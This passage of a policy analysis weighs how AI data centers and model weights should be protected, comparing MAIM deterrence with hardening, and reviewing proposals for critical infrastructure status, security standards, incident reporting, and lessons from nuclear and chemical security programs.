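Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that governments saw missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale." The Iranian, Russian and Ukrainian strikes of 2026 show that this restraint can disappear in wartime, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that norms about attacking AI infrastructure can change.

The strikes don't test the rest of the argument, because none was an attempt to stop a frontier training run. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes Iran's strikes on Amazon as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. The attackers didn't have to judge whether a project was close to superintelligence, and no laboratory had to decide whether to slow down to avoid being hit. The countries involved were already fighting, so the strikes also can't show whether sabotage in peacetime would start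 a war.

The exchange of attacks between Russia and Ukraine gives some reason for doubt. Each could reach the other's data centers, but that did not prevent the attacks, so vulnerability on both sides isn't enough to keep data centers safe. This doesn't refute MAIM, because MAIM is a threat against bids for dominance.

The evidence on delay is mixed. Amazon's Gulf sites stayed mostly offline for at least as long as the American lead that Wildeford and Delaney described, but Yandex said it had moved its much smaller supercomputers within weeks.

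### How much protection should a cluster have?

Supporters of MAIM still want strong protection for model weights. Hendrycks and his coauthors want to keep the weights from terrorists and dishonest employees, which is roughly the purpose of SL3 on RAND's scale. They consider protection against a superpower implausible and think attempting it could alarm other countries.

Delaney concludes that someone who favors MAIM should not pursue the highest security level. Lower security would let rivals see more of each other's projects and give them less reason to turn from cyberattacks to physical force. *Against racing to AGI* similarly warns that if clusters became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone.

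Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite:

| Issue | Mutual vulnerability | Mazarr's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Message to rivals | Expect sabotage if you seek dominance | We will not attack your AI projects |
| Clusters | Remote and not heavily hardened | Dispersed, hardened and sometimes concealed |
| Knowledge of rivals | Espionage at first, then inspections | Better intelligence and some openness |
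| Main safeguard | Either side can stop the other | Neither side gains much by attacking |

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

Both camps appeal to Cold War deterrence, which left cities exposed while protecting enough nuclear weapons to guarantee retaliation. Hendrycks and his coauthors would leave clusters exposed, as cities were, while Mazarr would protect them, as the weapons were, so that a first strike would achieve little. A cluster has something in common with both because it is a valuable civilian asset that might also produce decisive weapons.

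Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so no country suddenly gains the power to dominate the rest. If progress were sudden, resilience would also protect a country trying to dominate the others.

Many precautions don't require a choice between these plans. An off-site checkpoint, a spare transformer and good guards protect against fires, storms and criminals, but they would not keep a gigawatt campus running through a determined attack by a major power. They would weaken MAIM slightly by shortening the delays that minor sabotage causes. Underground construction, training across many sites, and SL5 conflict with MAIM much more.

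The case for giving up SL5 to preserve MAIM is weak. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that even theft of the weights can help stability by narrowing the gap between rivals. But a stolen model may spread further, including to the terrorists whom Hendrycks and his coauthors want to deny access. A laboratory that gave up SL5 would accept that danger for a deterrent that Delaney gives about a one-in-four chance of working.

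Inspections could remove part of the conflict by letting rivals check the size and purpose of a training run without copying the model. Hendrycks and Khoja call early work on such methods promising.

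## What further protection has been proposed, and how strong is the case?

Most proposals ask the US government to treat AI data centers as critical infrastructure, write a security standard for them and collect reports of attacks. The case for new rules is strongest for theft and tampering, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. It is weaker for interrupted training runs, which are so costly to companies that they already have good reason to prevent them.

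### Would critical infrastructure status help?

*The Invisible Backbone*, published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, asks the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector that includes chipmakers and model developers as well as data centers. A narrower proposal, published by American Security Project in June, would cover only data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, the threshold used in a 2025 executive order. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) also recommends that governments treat data centers as critical infrastructure, and that they spread them out geographically.

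Designating AI as critical infrastructure would mostly create work for the government, which would have to choose a lead agency, study the sector's risks and share intelligence with companies. Laboratories and data center owners could get free security software and help after an incident, according to Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official quoted in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Taxpayers would pay for most of this. Utilities would have few new duties, and data center owners would still not have to improve their physical security.

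Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), objects to calling AI itself critical infrastructure. In GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as a product of infrastructure such as data centers, which probably are critical. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI needs its own critical infrastructure sector because it has unusual risks, such as theft of model weights, and no regulator equipped to handle them. That is a good argument for protecting the weights, but it applies less to a data center's power and cooling, which resemble those of other industries.

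A new sector would also need a capable agency to lead it. Jessica Maksimov, who cowrote the August proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice. But Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Congress in April that 40 percent of CISA's posts in key areas were vacant and that the president's budget would cut another $707 million. Hayden expects agencies to fight over who leads. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

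Under a program called ANCHOR-CI, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in July 2026, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. The government could use it to add the few companies that run the largest clusters, which may be quicker than creating a new sector.

### A standard that becomes stricter in stages

IAPS wants a security standard for AI data centers. It would start with today's best practices and later add protection against the most capable states. NIST would write the standard with security agencies and industry, and NIST's July 2026 draft on threats to AI data centers is a first step.

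Owners would do most of the work, including controlling entry and checking equipment. A laboratory that rents its computers would have to choose a site that meets the standard and would probably pay for the improvements through higher rent. The standard would affect utilities mainly when their staff or equipment enter the site.

The government could apply such a standard without a new law by making it a condition of federal contracts and chip exports. A laboratory that built only in the United States and sold nothing to the government could still ignore it. Companies could also use the standard to show insurers, investors and customers how secure they are, though an outside audit would be more convincing than a company's own statement.

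Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to create a task force under CISA that would audit the physical, digital and personnel security of AI data centers, then work with companies on enforceable standards. The group doesn't say who would inspect sites after the first audit or what the penalties would be. American Security Project also wants federal minimum standards and notes that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers.

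IAPS and Americans for Responsible Innovation want DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund better defenses. IAPS suggests two new program managers, one for the security of AI hardware and one for physical supply chains. DARPA funding is among the easiest proposals to defend. SL5 may require tamper-resistant chips that don't exist yet, and a company that paid to develop the technology would also help its competitors. The research would impose no duties on existing sites.

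IAPS proposes that governments find out which data center components come from China and push companies toward more trusted suppliers. This proposal is harder to judge because it could reduce the risk of tampering but also worsen existing equipment shortages.

It would also add to a crowded area of law. At the April House hearing, where Visner (2026) discussed protecting space systems, Robert Mayer of the trade group USTelecom said several agencies already had overlapping powers over technology suppliers, and he asked Congress to align those powers before adding requirements.

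### Reports of attacks and near misses

IAPS wants AI companies to tell the government about security incidents and near misses, and wants the government to share declassified intelligence in return. It gives the example of a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023. The company didn't notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government, which an intelligence agency would have been better placed to check.

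A 2022 law provides for mandatory reporting of serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, and all three groups want it to cover AI data centers. But the law would probably not cover a break-in that didn't affect the computers. The American Security Project says physical intrusions at data centers are rarely reported to the authorities or the public, which makes it hard to know how common they are.

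Companies could start sharing this information themselves. The grid industry already has a center that collects physical security reports, and Visner chairs a similar one for space companies. It has more than 120 members, who provide most of its funding, and it monitors supply problems and space weather as well as hacking. Scott Algeier told the same hearing that data center and AI companies belong to the information technology industry's center, which takes no government money. That center works mainly on cyber threats, so it would have to do more on physical ones.

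Companies are reluctant to discuss their weaknesses without legal protection. In 2025, DHS suspended the council that had given them this protection in meetings with the government. Montgomery says industry leaders then canceled meetings and refused to share a working group's findings. ANCHOR-CI is the council's replacement, but Kolasky said it was still unclear whether it would be an improvement.

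The American Security Project also proposes a permanent group for the federal agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and AI data centers. The agencies would map how these systems depend on one another and hold joint exercises. Utilities would have to supply information and staff, and might recover the cost from their customers. The group could address the kind of poor coordination that contributed to the 2024 disconnections in Virginia. But the map would also be useful to an attacker, so the agencies would have to guard it.

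### Which work should stay at home?

Brookings is studying which AI work companies can safely do in which countries. Its August 2026 paper defines the problem, and policy options will follow by about May 2027. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer because it operates data centers abroad. Brookings says the views are the authors' own.

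The paper warns that host governments might demand data under local law or use a valuable site as leverage in a dispute. It also says stronger buildings and air defenses are unlikely to reliably protect a site against large numbers of cheap drones. A government that accepted this analysis might allow ordinary services abroad and keep frontier training at home. Training is easier to keep at home because it doesn't need to be near customers, as services that answer users in real time do.

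Keeping training in the United States would reduce the damage from a foreign strike, but it would not fully protect the weights, because running a frontier model in another country normally requires putting a copy of them there. Rules for building data centers abroad would therefore have to cover finished models as well as training. Under such rules, a company might have to give up a cheaper site or one that could open sooner. The US government could check compliance through its export licenses.

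Location matters because an owner can't move a data center when a conflict begins. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin contrasts data centers with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. He believes governments and companies can still reduce the risk, but some places are unsuitable for data centers.

The table compares the proposals. The entries on cost are estimates of who would end up paying.

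| Proposal | Harm it mainly addresses | Who would probably pay | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure status | All kinds, mostly through advice | Taxpayers | Little to check |
| Staged security standard | Theft and tampering | Owners, and laboratories through rent | Audits, contracts and export licenses |
| Public research | Theft and tampering | Taxpayers | Tests of the new technology |
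| Incident reports | Repeated attacks | Companies | Difficult, because a company can hide an incident |
| Joint planning with utilities | Interruption | Agencies, utilities and their customers | Exercises |
| Limits on work abroad | War damage, theft and foreign pressure | Companies that give up a preferred site | Export licenses and inspections |

### How nuclear plants divide the work with the government

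US nuclear plants have a clearer division of responsibility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat," which describes the attackers a plant's own security must be able to defeat. The commission publishes a general version and restricts access to the details.

The commission also tests whether the security works. Inspectors review each plant, and at least once every three years a trained team stages a mock attack against the guards. The plant must correct any serious weakness the exercise reveals. Plant owners pay for their own security and, through fees, for most of the commission's work.

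Federal rules don't require a plant's owner to have special defenses against an attack by an enemy of the United States, so defending against a foreign military is the government's job. The owner still has to prepare for attacks by smaller groups, including those helped by a dishonest employee.

AI data centers could have similar exercises. The United States has fewer than 60 operating nuclear plants, and the map described earlier shows 96 of the largest AI sites worldwide, so the number of inspections would be manageable. Testers could check whether they can enter a restricted room or bring in a forbidden device, and whether staff can restore a checkpoint at another site.

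The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker on why regulation is needed. A successful attack on a reactor could release radiation over a wide area, whereas destroying a training cluster would mainly hurt its owner and customers. Theft of a dangerous model is more like a reactor attack because it could harm people with no connection to the company. Nuclear rules are therefore a better template for protecting frontier weights than for keeping training runs on schedule.

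### The chemical security program that lapsed

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were more flexible. Companies that held large enough amounts of certain chemicals had to report them to the government. CISA decided which sites were high-risk, approved their security plans and inspected them. CISA set goals, such as controlling access to dangerous materials, but could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure.

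The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA could no longer require companies to report their chemicals or follow their security plans (CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*). It could only offer voluntary help and encourage companies to keep their protections.

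Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* puts the number of high-risk sites at about 3,300. Before the program lapsed, CISA made about 160 inspections a month, enough to visit each site every 21 months on average. It also checked 9,000 names a month for links to terrorism, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). Kelly Murray, then CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in a blog post that the country still had no program four months after the lapse (Murray, in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*). At the earlier pace, CISA would have missed about 640 inspections and 36,000 name checks by then.

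Critics in Congress questioned the program's effectiveness and cost and said it overlapped with other rules, while supporters feared that both the government and companies would lose expertise (Congressional Research Service, 2023). These issues are reasonable to debate, but the program expired before Congress had settled them.

The same thing happened to the legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats, which lapsed in September 2025 before Congress temporarily extended it. An AI security program with an expiration date could lapse too. Congress could avoid this by requiring regular reviews instead of setting an expiration date.

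### Would the rules cost too much?

Better guards and screening are affordable for companies that spend billions on each site. The American Security Project asks for at least $500 billion in extra spending on AI computing capacity by 2030, which is 250 times the $2 billion it wants for cyber and physical defenses.

The American Security Project argues that the extra capacity would let work continue when a site fails. That would work only if companies kept some of it free or could quickly pause less important work. Demand already exceeds supply, so they would probably fill most new sites with ordinary computing work. The $500 billion would therefore probably pay mainly for growth, though it might also improve resilience.

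Delay is a stronger objection. If an inspection kept a finished one-gigawatt site closed for a month, the owner would lose about $1 billion in revenue by Cleanview's estimate, which is half of what the American Security Project wants the country to spend on defenses.

Inspectors could avoid much of this delay by reviewing the plans before construction and checking the work as it proceeds. Sites already running would need more time, especially for changes to walls or electrical systems. Adopting rules early would reduce the number of sites that need such changes.

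### Can a company be expected to resist a state?

Owners can reasonably object that they didn't agree to fight a foreign military. Nuclear regulation partly answers this objection by limiting the threats owners must prepare for, but that limit would need changes to work for AI. A foreign government acting in secret is the most capable thief a laboratory faces, so a law that excused owners from preparing for anything a foreign enemy might do would exclude the main threat that SL4 and SL5 address.

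A better limit would depend on the method of attack. The owner would have to prepare for intruders, bribed employees and altered equipment, even if a foreign government was behind them. The government would have to defend against missiles, military drones and troops. RAND's security levels could help define the owner's share, because they already describe attackers by skill and resources.

The government's role in protecting data centers needs just as much work. US law prevents data center owners from stopping drones, so expecting them to defend themselves isn't realistic. The American Security Project adds that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI sites abroad. Customers and insurers can't know how much protection to expect until the government decides what it will provide.

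### Would the rules soon be out of date?

They could be. If the record for computing power at a single site kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would have almost 11 times as much after the two years it might take to write a rule:

2^(24 ÷ 7) = 10.8

Government plans also go years without updates. Montgomery told Congress that the latest final version of the national infrastructure protection plan was from 2013. The most recent plan the public could easily find for the communications sector, which covers some data centers, was from 2015. Montgomery wants the law to require updates every two years, but deadlines alone may not help, since DHS has already missed several.

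The chemical program's approach would go out of date more slowly because it set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. Such rules lead to more disputes with inspectors, since a company can claim that a cheap measure is good enough. Combining goals with specific requirements may work better. Requirements for locked rooms, visitor records and background checks should last for decades, while those for chips and data limits will need frequent revision.

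### Could disclosure help attackers?

Security reports can reveal which defenses a site lacks, so companies have good reason to keep them confidential. The nuclear and chemical programs both restricted access to sensitive details. An AI program could do the same and publish only general results, such as how many sites passed an inspection and how long the others took to fix their problems.

Too much secrecy can also hide failures and keep other companies from learning from them. Montgomery says CISA studied weaknesses in telephone networks four years earlier and still hasn't released the study. The government also disbanded a board before it finished investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies.

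Confidential reports to a government agency would avoid most of this problem if the agency used them to warn other sites. It could first remove the company's name and the details of its defenses. The agency's files would then be a valuable target, which is another reason to worry about CISA's staffing.

### Are commercial incentives enough?

Companies have a strong reason to prevent outages because idle chips are so expensive, so they should be willing to buy spare transformers without a legal mandate. A mandate would be easier to justify for a site that other people also depended on. Montgomery gives the example of a fault at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 that disrupted airlines, banks and phone companies and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day.

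Laboratories have a weaker incentive to prevent theft, because they lose money if a competitor gets their model but don't pay for all the harm a terrorist or hostile government might do with a copy. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that laboratories have commercial reasons to guard against criminals, competitors and dishonest employees. The December 2026 reports that placed OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3 fit this view, since SL3 is meant to stop roughly those attackers. But the laboratories may also have stopped there because stronger protection takes years to build, so the reports don't prove that money was the reason.

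Governments could close some of the gap without ordering companies to act. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) recommends that companies write security requirements into their own policies and that governments reward them for meeting them. A common standard would make this easier, since insurers could charge less for sites that had passed an independent audit. But insurers have little experience with stolen model weights, and insurance that covers the laboratory's losses may not cover the harm to everyone else.

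The chemical industry offers some evidence that rules can add to what companies do voluntarily. Bulk Transporter reports a DHS finding that sites increased their security measures by almost 60 percent under the program. The number of measures doesn't show how much safer the sites became, and some companies might have improved anyway. Still, the main chemical trade groups asked Congress to keep the program, so regulated companies apparently found the rules tolerable.
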